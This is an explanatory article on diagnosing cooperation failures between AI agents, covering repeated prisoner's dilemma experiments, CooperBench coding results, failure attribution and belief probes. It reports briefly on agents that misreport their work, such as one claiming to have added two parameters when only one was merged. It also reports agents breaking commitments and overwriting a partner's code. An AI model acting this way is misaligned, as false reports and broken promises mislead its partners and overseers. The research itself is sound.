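# Diagnosing cooperation failures between AI agents by reading their beliefs about each other

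## What a cooperation failure is and why beliefs matter

AI agents now often work among other AI agents, for example when they write code for the same project, negotiate for different owners, or draw on a resource they all need. A cooperation failure is an outcome that leaves the agents jointly worse off than they could have been by acting together. The cause may be what one agent believed about the other. For example, an agent that wrongly expects its partner to cheat will protect itself, and both lose. But an agent can also judge the other correctly and fail to act on that judgement, and some failures have nothing to do with beliefs. These cases can look identical from the outside but need different fixes. Researchers try to tell them apart by estimating what the agents believed, using both the agents' own words and the numbers that a neural network computes while it runs. Most of the direct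 evidence dates from 2026 and comes from small games with open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect.

Suppose two agents meet over many rounds, and in each round each agent either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns three points. Early on, one agent defects, the other responds by defecting, and from then on both defect and earn one point each per round. Each now expects the other to defect, and every further round seems to confirm that expectation. Defecting is sensible if the other agent will defect, because an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing. Each might return to cooperation immediately if the other did, but they don't find this out because neither tries cooperating.

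*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) recorded one side of this trap. A language model played thirty-round games against simple programs, one of which followed tit for tat: it cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this program for one that always defects. The average probability it gave to the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. If the model had cooperated once, the program would have cooperated in the next round.

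### Shared goals and partly opposed goals

Agents with the same goal can still fail because many goals have several incompatible solutions. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, as long as everyone uses the same side. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call such failures miscoordination. To produce one, they trained two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on different driving conventions. One copy learned to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling left, as in India. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The pair needed either a shared convention or a correct prediction of which way the other would pull. Nobody measured those predictions, so the experiment shows that the copies failed to coordinate but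 not what role their beliefs about each other played.

Communication does not always help agents cooperate. In *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on separate branches of one program, one agent states where it will insert a block of code, both agents explain their plans, and the merge still fails. *CooperBench* observes that each agent acts without being sure what its partner has changed, and can check little of what its partner's messages say.

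More often, the agents' goals only partly overlap. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet each agent can have a selfish reason to defect. Shared resources are the standard example. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language models managed a fishery, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the best models at the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

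A wrong belief can do damage even without such a temptation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) imagine two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row chooses, but would like Row to work on it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on the same one. If both choose C, each gets a payoff of 1. If Row wrongly expects Column to choose D and therefore chooses D, while Column chooses C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Correcting Row's belief about what Column wants completely fixes this failure.

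Correcting the agents' beliefs about each other would not have helped much in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where agents could help one another without giving anything up. The experimenters automated requesting information and supplying it, one at a time, to find out which step was failing. Several capable models withheld information even though they understood the objective. A 10% sharing incentive got such models to cooperate, which suggests that the problem was motive rather than belief.

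### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence comes from one social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, usually with these payoffs (the agent's own comes first):

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation yields six points in total and mutual defection yields two. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, splits the incentive to defect into two quantities. Greed is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is what it gains by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. In a related game, the stag hunt, greed is negative and fear is positive, so an agent does better to cooperate if it is confident enough that its counterpart will too. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive, so in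 a single round defecting earns more points whatever the agent believes about its counterpart's move.

Beliefs matter here because the agents interact repeatedly. An agent's move in one round can change what its counterpart does in later rounds, and how it changes depends on the counterpart's strategy. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another, which is high enough for cooperation to yield a higher expected payoff than defection against some strategies. They used the five fixed strategies below. A best response is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief about the counterpart. The last column lists the best response for an agent that knows which strategy it faces.

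| Strategy | Rule | Best response at a 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Cooperates first, then copies the counterpart's previous move | Cooperate |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Defect |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Defect |
| Random | Cooperates with probability 0.5 in each round | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the counterpart's first defection, then defects forever | Cooperate before that defection, defect after it |

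The set-up is common. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same payoffs and every strategy in the table except grim trigger, in ten-round games with models from four companies.

Counting defections is a poor way to find failures in such games, because defecting is the correct response to a program that always defects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a description of research the foundation wants to fund, also separates cooperativeness from pure altruism, because other agents can exploit one that always cooperates. Mutual defection leaves the agents "jointly worse off" under either of two readings of that phrase, but the readings differ when one agent defects on a cooperator. The pair then gets five points in total instead of six, so it has lost something. But no other outcome would make the cooperator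 better off without making the defector worse off, so Hammond and colleagues would not count this as a failure.

Dafoe and colleagues name clarity among the strengths of tit for tat, meaning that other agents can easily understand it. That clarity disappears in a long run of mutual defection. After ten such rounds, tit for tat, always defect and a grim trigger that has already fired all leave the same recent history, and the model in the opening example saw only the last ten rounds. It could have distinguished tit for tat from the other two by cooperating once, which would have lost it a point in that round. An agent can therefore hold a wrong belief because it never gathered the evidence to correct it, even if its reasoning was sound.

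### What "belief" means here

In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over something the agent cannot observe, and having one does not imply consciousness. A belief about a counterpart concerns its strategy, goal, knowledge or next move. For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.6 to its counterpart playing tit for tat, 0.3 to it always defecting and 0.1 to all other strategies. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies this definition to language models. The definition suits games well because the experimenter knows the true value of the hidden variable and can score the belief against it.

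Cooperation can fail in two places. The observation-belief gap is the distance between what is true of the counterpart and what the agent believes about it. The belief-action gap is the expected payoff, in points, that an agent loses by not playing the best response to its own belief. Suppose the counterpart plays tit for tat and both agents have been defecting. An agent that is 90% sure it faces a constant defector has a large observation-belief gap but, if it defects, no belief-action gap. An agent that is 90% sure it faces tit for tat and defects anyway has a small observation-belief gap but a large belief-action gap. The two failures produce the same moves, so telling them apart requires knowing what the agent believes.

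Agents can also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, which Dafoe and colleagues call recursive beliefs. An agent may defect even though it thinks its counterpart is willing to cooperate, because it thinks the counterpart expects it to defect. An investigator who asks only what an agent thinks its counterpart will do can miss such beliefs.

Philosophers usually require more of a belief than a probability distribution. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a language model belief-like. It should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, take a uniform form across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its behaviour. Sobotka and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy. They deliberately do not require use, because they want to find out whether the model uses the information. Under their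 definition, a model can "believe" something that has no influence on its choices. This is convenient for measuring the belief-action gap, but it means that finding a belief does not by itself explain a failure.

### Activations, layers, traces and probes

A readout is any procedure that estimates an agent's belief from its words or internal numbers. A stated belief is what the agent says when asked, or writes in its reasoning. A decoded belief is an estimate computed from the agent's activations.

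A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one game to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ between a game full of cooperation and one full of defection. If the model has inferred something about its counterpart from the game's history, that information must be in the activations.

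The model computes in a sequence of layers. It has a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its own contribution to those numbers. The model in the opening example has 48 layers with 5,120 numbers each, or about 246,000 numbers per token. Sobotka and colleagues took their numbers from the middle layers, where earlier research had found most of the high-level information about meaning, and from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its action.

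Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace is the easiest evidence to collect because it may contain an explicit guess about the counterpart ("it seems to copy my moves"). It is less clear how far to trust the trace, because the model may be justifying a choice it had in effect already made. The trace can also be incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found signs of concepts such as punishment and exploitation in the activations during many rounds where the model never mentioned them in its trace.

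A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen variable from a language model's activations. Researchers record activations from many games in which they know the counterpart's strategy, and fit a weighted sum to them. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes *w · h + b*, where fitting determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the counterpart plays tit for tat, a standard function converts this score into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers then test the probe on games they left out of the fitting. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might work out the counterpart's strategy by itself, and its success would reveal little about the language model. Even a good linear probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether that information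 affects behaviour, researchers can use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the language model runs.

### Where the question came from

Interest in these beliefs began with worries about systems more powerful than those in today's experiments. Clifton's January 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI, covers cooperation failures from mutual defection to extortion and war. It lists the ability to model other agents among the things that machine intelligence could change. In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues listed four capabilities that cooperation requires, starting with understanding other agents, including their beliefs. The others are communication, commitment and institutions.

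In a later overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even very intelligent agents may misunderstand each other, because the available data may fit many different models of another agent, especially when that agent gains by hiding what it knows. Two capable agents could then hold incompatible beliefs about each other and fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred. The overview suggests building "transparency tools for seeing how agents reason about other agents", but warns that reasoning about other minds may be unusually hard to inspect. A related proposal, in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025), is to apply interpretability methods to agents trained by trial and error, without redesigning them.

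In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that testing current models in toy games such as the prisoner's dilemma gives weak evidence about real deployments, partly because small changes in wording can change the models' behaviour and partly because the models have probably encountered these games in training. Tilli would rather study specific properties of agents, including how well they model others and what they assume about strangers. The objection applies more to inferring a model's general cooperativeness from its score in such a game than to using the game to learn why a particular agent defected. Tilli's argument makes that second use central, because nobody can predict what an agent will do elsewhere without knowing why it defected. In 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the British research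 agency ARIA in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a funding call that offers up to $1 million per project for research on the risks of interacting agents.

### The order of a diagnosis

To diagnose a cooperation failure, an investigator first uses the records of the interaction to establish that a better joint outcome was achievable and to find the point at which the agents lost it. The investigator then lists what could have caused the loss, including causes that involve no belief, because an agent that defects for some other reason may well hold a false belief too. Next, the investigator reads the agents' beliefs from their answers, traces and activations. These readings need to be checked, since a probe that seems to track a belief about the counterpart may only be reflecting the number of recent defections. Finally, the investigator changes the belief and tests whether the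 behaviour changes too.

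## Establishing from the records that cooperation failed, and where

The first part of a diagnosis requires only the task, the messages the agents exchanged, their actions and the result, not access to a model's internals. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma it is fairly easy to show that the agents could have done better, because the payoff table gives the best joint score and the list of moves is complete. In most other settings someone has to measure what the agents could have achieved.

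### Measuring the loss

*CooperBench* measures how well agents cooperate on programming. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same open-source program. Each agent works on its own copy and sees only its own feature's description, but it can send messages, which appear in the other agent's next prompt. The benchmark then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The features overlap by design, and in 77.3% of the tasks even the reference solutions conflict with each other. The features are still compatible. For every group of features, the experimenters wrote a joint solution and confirmed that it passes all the tests.

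The joint solution shows that a better outcome existed, but not that these agents could have reached it. To test that, the experimenters gave both features to a single agent. Working alone, GPT-5 succeeded in 315 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 307, almost half of the total. When two copies of the same model split the work, the GPT-5 pair succeeded in 183 tasks and the Claude pair in 168, roughly a quarter.

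The version of *CooperBench* presented at a conference in October 2026 adds two checks. The first covers only tasks where each agent can complete its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half the time, so weak coding cannot be the whole explanation. The second gave tasks to pairs of human developers, who solved nine in ten under constraints where the agents solved three in ten. This suggests that splitting the work is not what causes the agents to fail.

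Newer models have narrowed the gap between pairs and a single agent in some arrangements. In May 2026 the project's website, CooperBench (2026), reported results for pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could now share their changes through git, a version-control tool. These pairs came within five percentage points of a single agent. Pairs beat the single agent when one agent led and merged the other's work into its own, and both used a shared task list and shared notes.

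| Model and tasks | One agent | Two equal agents | Lead and member |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 652 tasks | 48% | 28% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 652 tasks | 47% | 26% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, 652 tasks | 56% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5, 469 tasks with sound tests | 66% | 59% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks with sound tests | 55% | 28% | not tested |

On a subset of about 50 tasks, the lead-and-member team succeeded in 31 with all its tools, in 20 without the task list and in 15 without the shared notes. The large drop without the notes fits the idea that the agents' knowledge of each other's work was the weak point, although notes also help an agent keep track of its own work.

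The last two rows of the table come from *Relic* (2026), which audited the benchmark's tests and found that 183 of the 652 tasks had faulty ones. In one, the public description names a parameter "compress" while the hidden test calls it "compression". In another, the description asks for two file formats and the test requires a third. Two agents can cooperate perfectly and still fail such a task, so an investigator should rule out a faulty test before looking for a cause in the agents. *Relic* also evaluated its own system, which had passed only 21 of the tasks removed after the audit, so removing them raises its pass rate. The removal hardly affects the comparison between one agent and two, since GPT-5.5 alone solved 33 more tasks than the pairs before it and 34 more after.

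Small gaps may also be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two set-ups that should have performed equally well on customer-service tasks. They differed by 10 percentage points in one run of 100 tasks and by 0 in the next. The gains reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the range of differences in those runs. With 652 tasks, sampling error alone is about five points either way if the two sets of runs are independent. Luck could therefore explain most of GPT-5.5's five-point gap, but not most of GPT-5's twenty-point gap.

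### Sorting the causes

A gap in success rates shows that pairs fail more often, but not why any particular pair failed. To find out why, *CooperBench* first listed ten visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, unanswered questions and promised changes that were missing from the merged program. GPT-5 then labelled every failed run. It could blame coordination only if it found evidence in the agents' conversation, and otherwise had to count the failure as ordinary bad coding. Human experts independently labelled 50 of the runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48.

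The experimenters then read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each a cause:

| Cause | What the experimenters saw | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly explained its work, and the other acted as if that work did not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised, or made promises its partner could not check | 32% |
| Communication | The agents did not get across their plans, questions or progress | 26% |

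Wrong expectations about the partner are the most common cause, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. With only 50 runs, the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be between 29% and 56%. The experts' agreement with GPT-5 also covers only the symptoms, and identifying the causes takes more interpretation.

More importantly for a diagnosis, "expectation" here describes what an agent did, from which the experimenters inferred that it had the wrong picture of its partner. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes one agent warning another about a clash. The second agent acknowledges the warning, then overwrites the first agent's code. It may have wrongly expected the merge to keep both versions, or it may have understood what would happen and carried on anyway. In the terms of the previous section, the transcript fits either an observation-belief gap or a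 belief-action gap.

*CooperBench* tested whether communication helps agents cooperate by removing the message channel, and the success rate did not change significantly for any model. Messages did reduce conflicts between the two agents' edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had such a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents used their messages mainly to agree on where each would edit, and much less to agree on what the code should do.

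In one case, two agents had to add options to the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent correctly stated that its option, which controlled whether upper and lower case count as different, should be off by default. The second agent later reported a version of the function with the option on. Neither agent noticed the mistake, even though no message had gone missing.

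These shares describe pairs of coding agents on separate branches and may not hold elsewhere. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of three other agent systems by hand. The most common type in one system, overlooking critical diagnostic data, made up 53% of its failures but never occurred in the other two. An investigator using a ready-made list of causes should therefore check that it fits the system.

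### Finding the decisive step

Once it is clear that cooperation failed, the investigator looks for the step that lost the better outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent's action at a given step in a failed run a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

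Who&When is a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures according to the definition and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The experimenters then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same errors. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for naming the step where the error occurred, but only 14.2% of its answers were correct, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

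Newer methods have surpassed those results. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) reports 72.3% accuracy for the agent and 50.0% for the step, using a method that first strips irrelevant material from the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reported the best step accuracy yet on both parts of Who&When, by modelling how an error spreads from one agent to the next. Every method it compared still found the agent much more often than the step. This is partly because naming the agent is easier. An agent may act dozens of times in a run, and a method that picks the wrong one of those actions still names the right agent. The step matters more for diagnosing beliefs, because the investigator needs to know at which point in the run to read them.

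High scores can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failures in which an agent left something out. On one set of customer-service runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 96% of the time. The paper therefore compares each method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. It also found that a language model did much better once it was told that an omission counts as happening when the agent gives up, so much of the model's apparent error had come from using a different definition of the "decisive" step.

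This matters for cooperation because agents often fail by not doing something. In the tit-for-tat example from the previous section, a single cooperative move could have ended the run of mutual defection, so by the definition above the model made a decisive error in almost every round. Choosing the earliest error identifies the round where the trouble began but misses the later rounds where the model's belief had become most wrong, and an investigator may well want to examine both.

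The definition also assumes that agents act one at a time. When they act simultaneously, either agent's action may count as decisive, or neither may. If two oncoming drivers crash because one pulled to their left and the other to their right, changing either driver's choice would have prevented it. If both agents defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, changing one defection to cooperation does not produce mutual cooperation, so neither defection is decisive. The investigator then has to consider both agents' choices together.

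Who&When Pro, a newer collection of 12,326 failures described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids some of the disputes over labels. To make each failure, its developers inserted a single error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step caused it. However, inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves. Even with this method, *DeFA* (2026) notes, some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

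Once the step is found, the explanation for the failure still needs testing. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. Suppose an agent computed a result and stopped without saving it. The new tasks might use different data and a different file format but still require a saved file. There must be at least three such tasks, and if the agent repeats the error in two-thirds or more of them, *ProbeAgent* treats it as a habit of the agent. If the error never returns, the paper attributes it to the original task. *ProbeAgent* does not study cooperation, but its method would carry over. An investigator who suspects that an agent ignores its partner's warnings could put similar warnings into new programming tasks and count how often the agent overwrites the partner's code.

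### What the records can settle

Before blaming an agent's judgement, an investigator should check whether the system around the agents worked. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) separates four mechanisms that carry information between agents and turn their decisions into actions. For each mechanism, a "diagnostic contract" defines what counts as a violation and which records could establish it.

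| Mechanism | Violation | Record that can settle it | Similar case that does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Information an agent needs is missing from its input | The exact input the agent received | The missing information was irrelevant to the decision |
| Admission | The system accepts or weighs reports against its own rules | The admission decision and each report's origin | The system correctly rejects a suspicious report |
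| State | An accepted item disappears, goes stale or gets overwritten | The shared state before and after the update | The task does not use the item |
| Action | A correct decision does not become a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt | The decision itself was wrong |

In one of Han's examples, a team reaches the right answer despite a failure that only the admission log shows. The team must choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA, with a weight of two each. Two reports support DELTA, with a weight of three each, but both are copies of the same wire story, and under the rules copies count once. BETA should therefore win by four to three. In one run the admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The team still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and corrected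 for it. Anyone who looked only at the answer would conclude that everything had worked. The public transcript wouldn't show the error either, because a run with a working admission step could have produced the same transcript.

A contract therefore allows three verdicts, depending on which complete runs could have produced the available records. If all of those runs break the rule, the records support a violation. If none do, the violation is ruled out. If only some do, the verdict is unknown. Losing a record can only add to the possible runs, so it can change "supported" or "ruled out" to "unknown", but never "supported" to "ruled out" or the reverse. A missing record also doesn't prove that something did not happen. For example, if nobody logged an agent's input, an investigator can't use the log to show that the input lacked a message.

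To test the contracts on runs where the true answer was known, Han froze each run just before the mechanism being tested acted, then continued it in three ways: unchanged, with that one mechanism broken, and with it restored. All three versions share the same history up to that point. If Han had rerun the whole system with a broken mechanism, the language models would have written different reports, which could have changed the outcome. The test covered 288 runs with a broken mechanism, 72 for each of the four mechanisms.

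When Han broke routing, state or action, the team always failed, because the task left it no other way to succeed. When Han broke admission, the team still answered correctly in 43 of 72 runs. Many of the other 29 failed only because the model reached its limit on output length. With a higher limit, the team answered correctly in 58 of the 72 runs. An investigator who finds either a broken mechanism or a failed task should therefore not assume the other.

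Han then asked a language model to find the broken mechanism in each case. The model identified 26% of the mechanisms from the agents' public outputs and 63% from the internal records. The public outputs revealed almost nothing except rejected actions. With the internal records, the model found every routing failure but still missed most admission and state failures.

The model was also overconfident, giving a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where Han had deleted the records needed for one. When the prompt stated the contracts, it did so in 53 of 533 cases. However, it often returned no valid answer to these longer prompts, so the comparison is inconclusive by the criteria Han had set in advance. The model's good behaviour on the benchmark did not fully carry over to a system that others had built. Deleting irrelevant records should not change a verdict, and it never did in 287 valid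 comparisons on the benchmark. In the other system, the verdict stayed the same in only 13 of 28 comparisons. Those 28 come from ten tasks in a single workflow, so they show that there is a problem but not how large it is. The model did remain cautious in that system when Han deleted the decisive record, answering "unknown" every time.

Most logs are too sparse for this kind of diagnosis. Han examined 156 published records of multi-agent runs, and none contained enough evidence to support a finding that any of the four mechanisms had been violated. In 147 the verdict was unknown throughout, and the other nine could only rule out one narrow kind of routing failure. Anyone who expects to diagnose a system later should therefore save each agent's exact input, the decisions to accept or reject reports, successive versions of any shared state, and a receipt for every action.

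### Failures that need no belief reading, and those that do

Suppose the records show that one agent sent a message and the other never received it. The second agent may well have held a false belief about the first, but the lost message accounts for that belief, and the repair is to deliver messages reliably. The same holds if shared notes lost an entry, or if an agent chose to cooperate and the system rejected its action. The investigator should still replay the run from that point with the fault fixed. If the agents now succeed, the fault explains the failure, but if they fail again, something else was also wrong.

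In one *CooperBench* run the agents exchanged no messages, and the merged program crashed because two of its files each needed the other to load first. The lack of messages explains why neither agent foresaw the problem, but not why neither wrote to the other. Perhaps each assumed that the other's work would not affect its own. That would be a belief about the other agent, so it would be worth reading.

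Records may explain only part of a broken promise. In *CooperBench*, one agent promised to add two parameters and reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one. Its partner relied on this false report and could not check it. Comparing the report with the code fully explains the partner's mistake, without access to the partner's activations. It does not explain why the first agent made a false report, and the reason may have nothing to do with what that agent believed about its partner.

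Expectation failures are the clearest candidates for reading an agent's beliefs. By definition, the partner explained its work clearly, and *CooperBench* puts every message straight into the recipient's next prompt, so the agent received the information. Han's contracts do not cover what the agent does with that information, because they leave out both an agent's incentives and errors in its reasoning. The agent may have misread the message, formed the right belief but not used it, or acted as it did for some other reason.

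The prisoner's dilemma example also belongs here, with one reservation. The log of moves was complete and the program followed its rule, but the model saw only the last ten rounds, which may have left out the earlier rounds where the program visibly copied its moves. An investigator could replay the later rounds with the full history in the prompt. If the model then cooperates, the shortened history caused the defection. If it keeps defecting against tit for tat, the records cannot explain the defection further, and the next step is to find out what the model believes.

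## Separating a wrong belief from other causes

Suppose an agent receives every move and message from a counterpart that plays tit for tat, but still defects. There are at least four possible explanations. The agent may wrongly believe that its counterpart always defects. It may have too little evidence to tell how its counterpart plays, and defect because that has the higher expected score. It may know that its counterpart plays tit for tat and prefer to exploit it. Or it may hold the right belief and want the points that cooperation would bring, but defect because its choice does not depend on that belief.

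Identifying an agent's strategy does not show whether a wrong belief caused the failure to cooperate. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on the moves of simple strategies, such as tit for tat and always defect, and used them to label the play of language models. An agent that expects betrayal and an agent that hopes to profit from betraying can both get the label "always defect".

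An agent's written plan to defect can have more than one cause. *When Agents Lie* (2026) examined games in which agents made commitments and often broke them. In the games with the most broken commitments, the agents' private plans described the deviation in advance more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its deviations. A plan makes a last-minute slip unlikely, but the agent may still have planned to defect because it wrongly expected the others to.

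### The belief at which cooperation starts to pay

This example uses the payoffs from the first section (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a 70% chance of another round. The counterpart plays tit for tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. The agent chooses at the start either to play tit for tat or to always defect, a restriction that keeps the arithmetic simple.

A game lasts 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 rounds on average, the first round plus 2.33 more. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points per round, or an average total of 10. An agent that always defects against tit for tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or an average total of 7.33.

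| Agent's policy | Counterpart plays tit for tat | Counterpart always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play tit for tat | 10 | 2.33 |
| Always defect | 7.33 | 3.33 |

Tit for tat therefore gains 2.67 points against one kind of counterpart and loses 1 point against the other. It is worth playing when 2.67*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which means *p* is at least 3/11, or about 0.27.

Economists call the beliefs below such a threshold the basin of attraction for "always defect". *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) reports that controlled experiments support using this basin to predict whether cooperation will emerge in the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma.

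An agent that believes its counterpart has a 0.2 probability of playing tit for tat should defect, but whether that belief is mistaken depends on the evidence the agent had. If one in five counterparts plays tit for tat and the game has just begun, the belief is right, and an agent that meets a tit-for-tat player was unlucky. If the agent still holds that belief after the counterpart has copied twenty varied moves in a row, the belief is wrong. To tell these cases apart, an investigator can look at many games in which the agent held that belief and check whether about one in five of the counterparts played tit for tat.

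A wrong belief can also be harmless. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues had their model play against a program that moved at random, the model identified the program with an accuracy of only 0.26 but chose the best action with probability 0.87, because defecting was the best choice in any case.

An agent could also use a third policy, which is to defect in the first round to see what its counterpart does, then cooperate from the second round on if the counterpart's first move was cooperative, and otherwise keep defecting. This policy earns 9.9 points against tit for tat and 3.33 against a constant defector, so it beats both of the other policies for any *p* between 0 and 10/11. A single opening defection may therefore be a sensible test of the counterpart, and an investigator should look at the next few moves before treating it as a failure.

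### Splitting the expected loss in two

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, split the loss an agent should expect from its action into two parts. Let *s* be the hidden state, which in this example is the counterpart's strategy, and let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value to the agent of choosing *a* in that state. E stands for the average over the agent's own belief about *s*. The expected regret of an action *a* is how much worse it does, on average, than the best action for each state:

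Expected regret = E[max over *a′* of *V*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)] = *R* + *I*

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*V*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max over *a′* of *V*(*s*, *a′*)] − max over *a′* of E[*V*(*s*, *a′*)]

*R* is the belief-action gap from the first section. *I* is the expected value of perfect information, or how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the state before it chose. An agent that knows the state can pick the best action for each state, so its payoff is maximized in each state and then averaged. An uncertain agent has to pick one action for all the states, so each action's payoff is averaged across states before the maximum is taken.

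Now consider two agents that both always defect. One gives tit for tat a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.1.

| Expected points | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From playing tit for tat | 8.47 | 3.10 |
| From always defecting | 6.53 | 3.73 |
| From choosing after learning the counterpart's strategy | 8.67 | 4.00 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 1.93 | 0 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.20 | 0.27 |

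Only the first agent acts against its own belief. But if the counterpart plays tit for tat, both agents lose 10 − 7.33 = 2.67 points, even though the second agent's *R* is zero. An investigator who measured only *R* would therefore miss the second agent's wrong belief. Measuring *I* wouldn't reveal it either, because *I* is also averaged over the agent's own belief, and an agent that is confidently wrong sees little value in finding out more. To detect the error, the investigator has to compare the belief with the counterpart's actual strategy.

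*I* is more useful for recognizing justified uncertainty. It peaks at 0.73 points at the threshold and falls to zero as the agent becomes certain either way. An agent near the threshold would gain the most from an easy way to learn about its counterpart.

### What happened when researchers measured both parts

Okcu and colleagues applied the decomposition to a single agent. The language model gpt-oss-20b moved through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its prompt showed the whole grid but none of its earlier moves. The hidden state was therefore the model's own position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, rather than another agent's strategy. The experimenters recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs and compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when it had to answer immediately.

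To estimate beliefs, they trained probes on activations from three layers, taken at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning. The probes for the key and the door were linear, and the probe for position was a small neural network. To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that best explain an agent's choices. Their version computes the value of each state as a weighted sum of activations and assumes that the model is more likely to choose moves that lead to higher-value states.

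| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less precise. On states the probes had not seen in training, the most likely decoded position was within one step of the true one in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after. The gap between moves and beliefs might therefore have shrunk because the model used the available information better, rather than because its beliefs about the grid became more precise. The gap also shrank, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning.

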